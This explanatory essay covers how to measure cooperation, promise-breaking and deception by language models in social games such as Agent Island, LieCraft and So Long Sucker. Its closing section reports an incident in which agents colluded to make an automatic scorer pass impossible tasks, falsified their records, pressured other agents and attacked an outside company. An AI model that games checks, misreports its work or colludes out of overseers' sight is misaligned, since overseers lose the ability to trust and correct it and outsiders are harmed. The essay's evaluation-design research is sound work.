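Suppose that three players remain and one of them has made a promise to an ally. If she keeps it, she has a two-in-three chance of reaching the final and a 33 per cent chance of winning the game. If she breaks it, she is certain to reach the final but has a 31 per cent chance of winning the game. If a coin toss decided the final, breaking the promise would give her a 50 per cent chance of winning.

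The jury deters betrayal less in earlier rounds. With four players left, a loyal player may have only an even chance of reaching the final, and so a 25 per cent chance of winning. A betrayal that guaranteed her a place in the final would raise her chance of winning to 31 per cent.

None of this requires a joint gain, because the jury takes the prize from the betrayer and gives it to her opponent. The jurors neither lose nor gain by punishing her, so a juror who admires a clever betrayal could just as rationally reward it. How much the jury deters betrayal therefore depends on what the jurors value.

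A finalist's chance of winning also depends on her opponent. If each finalist has betrayed one juror, their chances are equal again. A player does best against an opponent who has betrayed more of the jurors, so she may want to vote out someone the jury would trust. A reputation for loyalty, which protects a player in the example game, can therefore make her a target in a game with a jury.

Murphy prints extracts from one game that a player won despite betraying another. In the third round, QSZX did not vote against PXBB because, by its account, the two had agreed to spare each other. PXBB voted against QSZX in that round and went on to win. The runner-up, XTFR, had made similar agreements, but with exceptions for evasive or contradictory behaviour. It told the jury that its vote against a close ally in the last round proved that it put its rules above loyalty.

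Exceptions like these make betrayal hard to identify because a player can always claim that the exception applied. Conditional promises caused a similar problem on *Golden Balls*. With three players left and no abstentions allowed, a player who has promised to spare both others must break one promise. One game cannot show how juries usually treat such votes, but Murphy has published the logs of all 999 games, so other researchers could check whether jurors vote against finalists who broke agreements with them.

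### Votes for models from the same provider

Jurors tended to favour finalists from their own provider, the company that developed them. Murphy examined how each juror voted in finals between models from different providers. After adjusting for how popular each provider's finalists were overall, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.7 to 11.8 points.

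The preference varied by provider:

| Finalist's provider | Support from other providers' models | Extra support from the same provider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61% | 15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 41% | 10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 41% | 7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 50% | 3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | 45% | 3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |

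(The first column of percentages comes from the analysis that assumes an equal preference for every provider.) Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. Murphy says the effect is concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists, but the estimates for Google and xAI are too imprecise to support that.

The payoffs do not explain this preference, since a juror gains nothing whichever finalist wins. The players were anonymous, so jurors were probably responding to how the finalists wrote or played. Models from the same provider may share a style or find the same arguments convincing. Murphy's analysis does not distinguish between these explanations.

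A preference of this size can affect who wins. One juror's vote decides the final only if the other four split evenly, which happens three times in eight if each is equally likely to choose either finalist. An OpenAI juror with a 15.7-point preference would therefore raise an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning by about 6 points. That may explain part of OpenAI's lead in the ranking, but its finalists also did well with jurors from other providers.

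### The Elimination Game and the Buyout Game

lechmazur, in *Elimination Game Benchmark*, describes a similar game and ranks 24 models, the newest of them from early 2025. The two games differ in several rules:

| | Agent Island | Elimination Game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 7 | 8 |
| Private talk in each round | Each player picks a partner | Three exchanges in pairs |
| Ties in elimination votes | Random draw | New statements and another vote, then earlier votes, then a random draw |
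| Jurors | 5 | 6 |
| What the ranking rewards | Winning | Finishing as high as possible |

The last difference matters most for betrayal. Points on the Elimination Game's leaderboard appear to run from 0 for last place to 1 for first, in steps of one-seventh, so second place is worth 6/7 of a point. Suppose again that a player in the last three has a two-in-three chance of reaching the final if she keeps her promise. If she then has an even chance of winning the final, her expected score is 6/7. If she breaks the promise, she is sure to reach the final and scores at least 6/7, even if every juror votes against her. Betrayal is therefore the better choice if it leaves her any chance of winning, and the jury no longer deters it.

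This reasoning applies only to players that have been told their finishing place counts. A model told only that the last survivor wins still has to account for the jury. If a tester gives players one goal and ranks them by another, a model can rank low by pursuing the goal it was given.

GPT-4.5 Preview and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were practically tied for first place, with ratings of 6.68 and 6.66. Gemini 2.0 Flash came last with 3.22. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but in the messages that lechmazur quotes, models were already planning for the final. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had to drop its closest ally, who was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". DeepSeek R1's reason for removing a player was that "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours". The reasoning version of Claude warned a member of a four-player alliance that "Someone must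 be fourth in that hierarchy." The same problem makes some coalitions unstable in the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues. lechmazur chose the quotations because they were entertaining, so they do not show how often models reasoned this way.

The benchmark also reports a "buddy betrayal rate", how often a model betrays someone it has talked to in private. But private talk does not always involve a promise. In one message, Gemini 2.0 Flash told another player, "Vote P6 or I vote you." If it had then voted against that player, it would have carried out a threat without breaking any agreement. Some broken alliances may also have been mistakes, since in several messages models complain that their partners had forgotten which players were already out.

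lechmazur also ran a version with public statements only. Comparing it with the full game could show how much the results depend on secret alliances, since a player in the public version cannot promise different things to different people without everyone seeing it.

The Buyout Game adds money to this kind of contest. Players start with unequal balances and can transfer money to one another. Transfers can give two allies a reason to stay together to the end, because they can agree that whichever of them wins will share the prize equally with the other. The winner would still have to keep that promise when she had nothing more to gain by it, as Nick would have had to if he had stolen the jackpot on *Golden Balls*.

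A player could instead pay for a vote in advance, taking the risk that the recipient won't keep the promise. A recipient who then votes against her has clearly betrayed her, and the size of the payment shows how much she risked. Unequal balances make other votes harder to interpret, because players may fear a rich opponent who can buy support, whatever she has promised. Testers can assign balances at random to avoid confusing the effects of wealth with those of a model's behaviour.

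### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed So Long Sucker in 1950 as a game that nobody can win without breaking an alliance. Each of four players starts with seven chips of her own colour. Players take turns placing chips on piles, and when two chips of the same colour are placed consecutively on a pile, the player with that colour captures it. She discards one of the chips and keeps the rest. A player who has no chips when her turn comes is out unless somebody gives her one, and the last player left wins.

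Players need each other's help to capture piles and stay in the game, so they make deals, but the rules do not enforce them. Only one player can survive, so even the most successful allies must eventually turn on each other. A player who never betrays anyone will normally lose, so counting betrayals partly measures how well a model plays. A more informative measure would be whether a model makes unnecessary promises or breaks promises before it has to.

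In January 2026, an informal project used the game to test language models for deception and reported results from 162 games. The developer published the raw logs and said people had reviewed the analysis of manipulative phrases. The figures still need caution, partly because the sample is small. If a model has a one-in-four chance of winning, its measured win rate over all 162 games could easily be off by 7 percentage points. If the games were split equally among four versions of the rules, the win rate within each version could easily be off by about 13 points.

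It is also hard to tell lies from errors, because a model that has lost track of the game may make false statements without trying to deceive anyone. People who tried the public version complained that the bots repeated themselves and seemed not to understand the game. One said that the bots kept describing a move as the player's first when it was not. Complaints about the public version do not prove that the 162 recorded games had the same fault, but the logs would need checking for it.

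A commenter on the forum post *So Long Sucker* suggested that skilled players might learn to tell the truth early and believe nobody near the end, in which case a low rate of deception would not mean that they were more honest by nature. A difference in the rate between weaker and stronger models could reflect a difference in character or in skill.

### Voting blocs without a reason to compete

In all these games, a selfish player has a reason to join a bloc. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that reason in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They gave groups of models a shared goal and no reward for favouring anyone, then varied what the agents knew about one another.

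The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In each round of the exclusion game, every agent votes to remove another agent and sends a message to two others. An agent is removed if it gets about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a target size within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for groups of 25. The target is the size of the smallest family, so a group of nine split equally among three families has a target of three.

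The researchers ran each version 50 times. In some versions the agents saw no family labels. In others the prompt gave each agent its own family label and those of the other agents. These labels were either correct or shuffled so that every agent had a false one.

To find voting blocs, the researchers checked how often an agent's next vote matched the vote that another agent had just told it about. They then grouped together the agents that often agreed, and scored how closely these groups matched the families. A score near 0 means no match beyond chance, and 1 means a perfect match. These are the scores for groups with equal numbers from each family:

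| Agents | No labels | True labels | False labels, compared with the label shown | False labels, compared with the true family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Agents from the same family formed blocs only when they were labeled by family. When the labels were false, agents formed blocs by label, largely regardless of their true families. Results were similar when one family was larger than the others.

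When the researchers gave models a false family label and asked which family they belonged to, 78 per cent of the answers repeated the label and only 11 per cent gave the true family.

The family names were not essential either. Del Giudice and colleagues also labelled agents with colours such as teal and coral instead. In groups of nine with three agents of each colour, the score was 0.82 when the colours matched the true families and 0.95 when each colour included agents from different families. Agents were therefore not just acting on what they had learned in training about the reputation of Gemma or Qwen.

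The blocs made the groups less successful. This table combines groups with equal and unequal families:

| Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Success with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 88.7% | 95% |
| 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The voting rule helps explain why. In a group of nine with three agents from each family, removing an agent takes six votes, so no family can do it alone. Two families can combine to remove the third, but removing one of the six remaining agents then takes four votes. If each remaining family votes only against the other, neither has enough votes, and the group never gets down to three. Real groups often got past this point, so their members did not always vote with their own family.

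Labels also slowed the groups. Groups of nine averaged 13.9 rounds with true labels and 12.0 without. If everyone agreed to remove the agent with the lowest number each time, a balanced group of nine could finish in six rounds.

Del Giudice and colleagues describe the game as having no individual stakes, but the agents may not have understood it that way. The prompt specified that they would win if few enough agents remained active, but not whether agents already removed would share the win. An agent that thought it had to survive to win would have a selfish reason to join a bloc, and in balanced groups its own family would be the right size to fill the remaining places. If the agents understood the game this way, they were competing for places and using the labels to choose their allies.

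A second game makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. In that game, the agents elected a leader by a three-quarters majority, and nobody left the game. Labels again split the votes, but the scores with true labels were lower, at 0.24 to 0.53 compared with 0.55 to 0.76 in the exclusion game. In groups of 12, the success rate fell from 99 to 86 per cent. The larger effect in the exclusion game could come from a wish to survive, but the games also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether it does.

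The agents also had little besides the labels to tell one another apart at the start. In a game with contributions, they could vote according to what each player had given. Labels might then matter less, or they might influence which players the agents forgave for keeping their points. The experiment used only a handful of open-weight models, so other models may respond differently.

### Controlling both payoffs and labels

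A voting bloc in Agent Island or So Long Sucker may be a sensible response to the payoffs. The labelling experiment shows that models can also form blocs because of labels that carry no useful information. If models from one provider vote together, a tester therefore cannot tell from the votes alone whether they are responding to the payoffs, following a label or both.

A researcher could test whether payoffs or labels cause blocs by running the exclusion game in four versions, with labels shown or hidden and with removed players either sharing the group's win or losing it. The instructions should make clear whether removed players share the win. If blocs form with hidden labels only when removed players lose, the payoffs are the likely cause. If blocs form whenever labels are visible, even when everyone shares the win, the labels are the likely cause. If blocs are strongest when labels are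 visible and removed players lose, the models may be using labels to find allies in a real competition.

In the example game, the tester could assign colour labels at random, so they are unrelated to how much each player contributes. She could then compare how often players vote against a contributor of a different colour with how often they vote against a free-rider of their own. Players who care about contributions should vote against the free-rider. If they remove the contributor instead, they give up 20 points in the next round's pot to protect someone who shares their label.

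Jurors in Agent Island favoured their own provider's models without being told who they were, so hiding names does not always prevent this bias. The tester can keep it from affecting the final by choosing jurors from providers other than the finalists'. She can also use only one model from each provider, which rules out same-provider votes but makes it impossible to study them.

### The missing split-or-steal result

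None of these elimination games ends with a split-or-steal choice, in which finalists either share a prize or try to take all of it. A jury decides the final in Agent Island and the Elimination Game, and the labelling experiment has no prize to divide, so the games provide no figure to compare with the 53 per cent of *Golden Balls* finalists who split.

The 2026 experiment *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* uses the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which stealing also protects a player against a stealer. Results from such games are therefore not a reliable guide to how often models would split when stealing offers no such protection.

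Agent Island could supply this result if a split-or-steal game replaced its final jury vote. After the five eliminations, the two finalists would exchange messages and then each choose whether to split or steal a pot. The tester would already have a record of the promises they made in earlier rounds and whom they voted against. To measure the effect of that history, the tester could also have pairs of models play for the same pot without any earlier rounds.

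## Measuring cooperation and betrayal

Suppose a tester runs the example game many times and finds that one model steals in 60 per cent of its finals and another in 30 per cent. The second model may be more cooperative, or it may have met different opponents, misread the rules or made promises that the first model never made. The tester can often use the game records to distinguish these explanations, but she has to work out the payoffs of the moves before interpreting them.

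### What each move was worth

In a single split-or-steal game, a player who splits gives up, on average, half the pot times the chance that the opponent splits. With a pot of 140 points, a model that always splits gives up an average of 42 points a game against opponents who split 60 per cent of the time, but only 7 against those who split 10 per cent of the time. Two models with the same split rate may therefore have passed up very different gains from stealing.

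In a repeated game, a move's value also depends on how the opponent responds to it. Take the last two rounds of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, after eight rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows what a player earns in those two rounds against two kinds of opponent:

| Moves in rounds 9 and 10 | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
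| Cooperate, cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 8 | 8 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 8 |
| Defect, defect | 6 | 10 |

Defecting in rounds 9 and 10 is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator, but against tit-for-tat it earns 2 points less than waiting until round 10. The two opponents behave identically up to round 9, so the player can't tell which one she faces. If she thinks they are equally likely, defecting twice and waiting both earn 8 points on average. The tester should therefore compare each choice with the best choice given what the player could have known, as well as with the best reply to her actual opponent.

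When the opponents are language models, nobody knows their strategies in advance, but the tester can replay the game. She copies it up to the move in question, changes that one move, lets the other players continue, and averages the results over many copies. Experimenters can't do this with people, who would remember the first game.

### Inferring a strategy from moves

The next question is what rule a player was following. Here is an invented six-round history, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

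| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Both players cooperate 100 per cent of the time. The opponent's only defection comes in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer answer it. If a programmed opponent defects in round 3 instead, the players separate:

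| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | C |

A player who defects only in round 4, after the tester defects in round 3, looks like tit-for-tat but could be an unconditional cooperator who defected by mistake. Suppose players make the wrong move 5 per cent of the time. Over six rounds, tit-for-tat produces this sequence with probability 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent, and an unconditional cooperator produces it with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.05, or 4 per cent. The evidence favours tit-for-tat by 19 to 1. With an error rate of 20 per cent the ratio falls to 4 to 1, so the tester needs to provoke an erratic model several times to distinguish the two strategies.

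More generally, she can sort a player's moves by what happened in the previous round. The table adds *win-stay, lose-shift*, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S:

| Last round: player, opponent | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C | C | C |
| C, D | C | D | D | D |
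| D, C | C | C | D | D |
| D, D | C | D | D | C |

When two cooperative models play each other, most rounds follow mutual cooperation, and those rounds give no information about which of the four a player uses. Ten rounds that follow a defection may be more informative than a thousand that follow mutual cooperation.

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They logged how often players retaliated and forgave, and included opponents that always defected, played tit-for-tat or chose at random. The random opponent is especially useful for inferring strategies because its defections don't depend on what the player did. But the situations in the last two rows of the table still arise only if the player herself defects.

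### Deciding what counts as a betrayal

To code a betrayal, the tester needs a promise and an act that breaks it. The player's stated reasoning can then help to explain the act. These invented finals all end in a steal:

| What the player told her opponent | Her private reason | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "I will split." | The opponent will split, so stealing pays double | Betrayal, apparently from greed |
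| "I will split." | The opponent is going to steal | Betrayal, apparently from fear |
| "I will split." | Choosing "steal" divides the pot equally | Broken promise, probably a mistake |
| "I will split if you promise to." (No promise came.) | The opponent refused to commit | Defection only |
| "I am going to steal." | Stealing earns more | Defection only |

The betrayal rate should be the number of broken promises divided by the number of promises made. A model that promises to split in 90 finals and steals in 18 of them breaks 20 per cent of its promises. Another that promises to split in 10 finals and steals in 5 of them commits fewer betrayals but breaks 50 per cent of its promises.

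Coders should label the messages before they see the final choice, because a vague remark looks more like a promise once the speaker has stolen the pot. Raw agreement between two coders overstates their reliability when promises are rare. If each labels a random 10 per cent of messages as promises, they will still agree on about 82 per cent of messages. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With actual agreement of 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

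Xie and colleagues sort every message into one of 15 types, with separate labels for promises, conditional offers, threats and deception. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.82 on these labels. For the full experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the messages and scored each player's written explanation of its move for motives such as helping the other player, self-interest and intent to deceive. Software counted the moves.

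One of their example reports is a clear betrayal. A player wrote in round 9, "I will keep cooperating to the end," and defected in round 10. A second case is less clear. Kimi-K2-Thinking played GPT-5.1 in a ten-round game whose length both knew, and got these scores out of 100:

| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Stated concern for the other player | Stated self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
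|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Kimi's moves gave almost no warning that it would defect in the last round, but its explanations became more selfish and its promises weaker. Xie and colleagues write that self-interest overtook the cooperative motive as the end approached. On average, this happened only in round 10, which supports a gradual drift better than an early decision to defect. Kimi also avoided any clear commitment about the last round, so by a strict definition of betrayal, it defected without betraying anyone. This resembles the *Golden Balls* finalists who chose words they could later defend.

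Across the benchmark, reasoning models tended to score much better for their explanations than for their messages. On the hardest games, which involve hidden information, GPT-5 pro scored 92 for reasoning and 67 for communication, while people scored 78 and 85. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". The pattern isn't evidence about honesty, because the judge also rated messages for clarity and persuasiveness, and a skilled liar can do well on both.

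Using a model as judge raises another doubt, because Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the 11 models it scored. Xie and colleagues report that the judge's scores agreed strongly with those of three experts on 200 games, and that a different judge gave the same main findings. They also report no significant favouritism towards models from the judge's own family.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) measures willingness to defect more directly, by letting players choose a side. At the start of each mission, five models each secretly choose to be a cooperator or a defector, and defectors learn what everyone else picked. The players pass round a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that helps or harms the mission. They then discuss who played what and may accuse someone of being a defector. Even honest players sometimes have to play a harmful card, so a defector can plausibly deny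 sabotage. Each model writes a private note to itself before every action.

In more than 1,000 games with 12 models, none newer than 2025, the share of cooperator choices ranged from 95 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that a defector would earn an estimated 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator, to make up for the risk of an accusation. This complicates the comparison, because a model told to score as highly as possible could choose to defect for the extra points alone.

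Yet the two models that ranked highest overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, chose to cooperate 95 and 88 per cent of the time. They may have played better, or defecting may have earned less against real opponents than estimated. The tester could find out which by replaying missions with the role switched.

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but their breakdown of deceptive statements suggests something milder. Among the deceptions that succeeded, plain falsehoods made up 9 per cent for one model, 1 per cent for another and none for the other ten. The models mostly deceived by steering the discussion or shifting blame. The breakdown excludes failed lies, so the models may have told more lies than it shows.

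A player who secretly chooses the defector role hasn't betrayed anyone either, because the rules permit it and she has promised nothing. She betrays the others if she assures them that she is on their side and then sabotages the mission.

### Ranking the players

Testers usually want to compare models as well as single moves, and in games with several players the standard tool is the *Plackett–Luce model*. It gives each player i a positive skill λᵢ. The probability that i wins is her share of all the skill in the game:

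λᵢ / (sum of the skills of all players).

Murphy used this model to rank the players in Agent Island, where GPT-5.5 has a skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 has 3.10. Between these two, GPT-5.5 should win with probability

5.64 / (5.64 + 3.10) = 0.645.

Murphy reports 0.644, after averaging over the uncertainty in both skills. Every game in Agent Island has more than two players, so this is the chance that GPT-5.5 wins a game, given that either it or GPT-5.2 wins. If five players with a skill of 1 join them, GPT-5.5 wins 41 per cent of games and GPT-5.2 wins 23 per cent, so GPT-5.5 still wins about 64 per cent of the games that either of them wins.

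The model can also predict a full finishing order by applying the rule again to the remaining players. With skills of 5.64, 3.10 and 1, the strongest player has a 58 per cent chance of coming first, and the second-strongest then has a 76 per cent chance of beating the third, so the players finish in order of skill 44 per cent of the time. Murphy uses only the winner of each game, and notes that rewarding more places would make it faster to estimate the skills.

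A ranking can mislead when some models have played very few games. Every model in Murphy's analysis starts with an expected skill of 1, and its games then move the estimate up or down. One model that lost its only game still ranks 20th of 49, with a 95 per cent interval for its skill of 0.02 to 3.35. It ranks just ahead of a model that won 28 of its 281 games.

The formula also assumes that the ratio between two players' chances stays the same whoever else is playing. Alliances break this assumption, because if two players always vote together, a third player's chances depend on whether both are in the game. Murphy acknowledges the problem, since jurors in Agent Island favoured finalists from their own provider.

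Even a perfect estimate of skill would not measure cooperativeness. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and two constant defectors each meet the other three in ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Games won | Games tied | Games lost | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tit-for-tat player | 0 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| Each constant defector | 2 | 1 | 0 | 38 |

The defectors never lose a match, and tit-for-tat never wins one, because it can't defect more often than its opponent. But the tit-for-tat players finish with more points, since they earn 30 each when they play each other. The defectors therefore rank first by wins but last by points, even though both rankings describe the same behaviour. The tester should report cooperation, broken promises and success separately.

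### Counting games instead of votes

One game can produce dozens of votes and messages that influence one another. A persuasive speech may lead four other players to vote the same way, and a single defection can set off retaliation for the rest of a repeated game. Treating each of these moves as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is.

Suppose a tester has 100 games with five votes in each, and half of all the votes go against a cooperator. The margin of error depends on how closely votes in the same game resemble each other. With m votes per game and a correlation of ρ between them, the total number of votes has to be divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ:

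| Correlation within a game | Equivalent number of independent votes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.3 | 227 | ±6.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |

Murphy's estimate of same-provider voting rests on 3,601 pairs of jurors and finalists. Each final has five jurors, and each juror's vote supplies two pairs, so the pairs come from only about 360 games. He therefore calculated the margins of error by game. A simpler method is to reduce each game to one number, such as the share of promises kept, and compare those numbers.

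Xie and colleagues ran 50 games for each pairing and report that the standard error of their behavioural rates fell below 0.01 after about 30 games. In a one-shot game, a model that cooperates half the time would have a standard error of 0.09 after 30 games. Their figure can hold only where the games had almost identical outcomes or where they pooled many pairings.

Running more games with the same prompt doesn't show how a model would behave if the story changed. In *LieCraft*, Gemma 3 27B cooperated 100 per cent of the time when the game was about insurance claims and 12 per cent when it was about policing, although the underlying rules were the same. To generalise beyond one story, a tester needs many stories, and their number limits how much she can conclude, however many games she runs.

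### Other explanations for the same moves

A model that defects may have misunderstood what its choice does. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied groups in which helpers lost nothing by helping, so greed couldn't explain a failure to help. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Yadav and colleagues separate failures to cooperate from failures of competence. A tester can do something similar by having a program take over part of the task, such as answering every request for help. If the group's result then improves greatly, the models probably weren't helping enough. If it stays poor, they probably couldn't use the help.

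Asking the model about the rules is an easier check, but the questions can teach it something it had missed. To keep them from affecting the real game, the tester can ask them after the model has chosen, in a copy of the conversation.

*Role-play.* Words such as "betray" and "defector" may lead a model to act a part. Olson and colleagues borrow the term "magic circle" from game studies for a space in which players set aside normal social rules, and they argue that models behave differently once they recognise a game. They wrote ten versions of *LieCraft* with the same mechanics, one a fantasy quest and most of the others set in places like hospitals and loan offices. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate:

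| Model | Fantasy quest | Average of all ten themes | Lowest theme | Highest theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 95% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 88% | 57% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 78% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 53% | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% | 13% | 29% |

Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen defected more than usual in the fantasy quest, consistent with the argument, while Gemma defected less. Averaged over all 12 models, cooperation was 60 per cent in the fantasy quest and 54 per cent in a financial crisis, so an obvious game doesn't always produce the most defection.

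A theme can also reverse which choice is right. In the criminal theme, cooperating means carrying out a crime, and the alternative is to go along with undercover police. Claude and GPT-4o had their lowest cooperation rates in this theme. A tester can isolate the effect of wording by keeping the story fixed and changing only the labels, for instance by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with two neutral letters in half of the games.

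The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model may repeat the standard answer, defection, without looking at the payoffs. One control is to tell the familiar story with payoffs that make this answer wrong. With R = 5, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, cooperation earns more whatever the other player does. A model that still defects and explains that defection always dominates is repeating the textbook answer.

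Olson and colleagues invented a new game partly because strategy guides for Diplomacy and similar games are widely available online. Xie and colleagues chose classic games because theory and decades of human experiments provide a baseline for the models. The two approaches work well together. If a model plays a classic game the same way as a disguised version with the same payoffs, recall probably isn't the main cause of its behavior.

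A model's explanation may sound convincing and still have little to do with its choice. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure the quality of the stated reasoning, not the hidden computation behind it. A tester can look for a mismatch by changing something the explanation never mentions. If a model's explanation for its vote cites only contributions, but the vote changes when she swaps the players' colour labels, the explanation is incomplete or wrong. She can also edit the private note that a model wrote before acting. If the model still steals after she changes "they will steal, so I must too" to "they will surely split", fear of a steal was probably not the reason.

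Awareness of being tested is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a tester can't be sure that any version of a game looks real to the player. She can vary the clues that it is a test, for example by presenting the same payoffs once as an experiment and once as a routine business task. If cooperation differs between the two, it is safer to plan for the lower figure. She should also treat any score that players know about as part of their payoffs, since they may play for the score instead of the points.

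In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that should have been working separately on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together to make the automatic scorer pass those tasks anyway. Some also altered their own records, and whenever the investigators saw agents reason about doing so, the agents' aim was to fool the scorer.

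### When people do not want the players to cooperate

According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents in that incident cooperated by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, stalled for a while, and then apparently gave in.

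Whether helping was a sacrifice depends on payoffs that nobody had written down. Many of the agents believed they had already seen an answer that would disqualify them, and a recruiter told one such agent that it had no score to lose. If that was true, the agent lost nothing by helping and faced no dilemma. But as far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer never checked whether agents had seen an answer. Such an agent could still have passed by cheating, so it may have given up a great deal without knowing it.

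The same difficulty affects any open-ended simulation without a payoff table. An observer can count thefts, gifts and alliances, but she can't tell which of them were defections because she doesn't know what the alternatives would have earned. She also can't compare an agent's choice with the best reply, so she can only describe what the agents did and what they said about it.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so they may give in to repeated requests. They have also learned from human writing that is full of solidarity and sacrifice. Or their training may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result. Rubin presents these as hypotheses.

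A game with known payoffs could help test whether players cooperate because they are agreeable. The tester would offer players the same chance to give up some of their own payoff to help others, and vary only how many times the others ask. If players help after five requests but not after one, persuasion matters. If they help without being asked, agreeableness is a poor explanation. Testing whether shared rewards in training lead a model to cooperate would require two versions of the model that differ only in whether their training included those rewards.

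The investigation's records were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but as Mother Jones reports, they were not confident that they would have caught it. Agents had also falsified actions or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though the cases they found were small tests. The software running a designed game should keep a record of every move where players can't reach it, and people should check a random sample of a model judge's decisions.

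The agents in this incident cooperated well, but their gains as a group came at the expense of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, the AI company that about 700 of them attacked. Their behaviour would have scored as a success on an ordinary cooperation rate, because that measure includes only the players' own payoffs.

A tester can measure whether players cooperate less when cooperation harms an outsider. Suppose four players have 10 points each, the organiser doubles their contributions and divides the total equally among them, and an outsider loses 15 points for every 10 contributed. If all four contribute everything, they gain 40 points between them and the outsider loses 60. The players still face a social dilemma among themselves, but full cooperation leaves the five people 20 points worse off in total. The tester can run the game with and without the outsider's loss, telling the players each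 time whether it applies, and compare how much they contribute.
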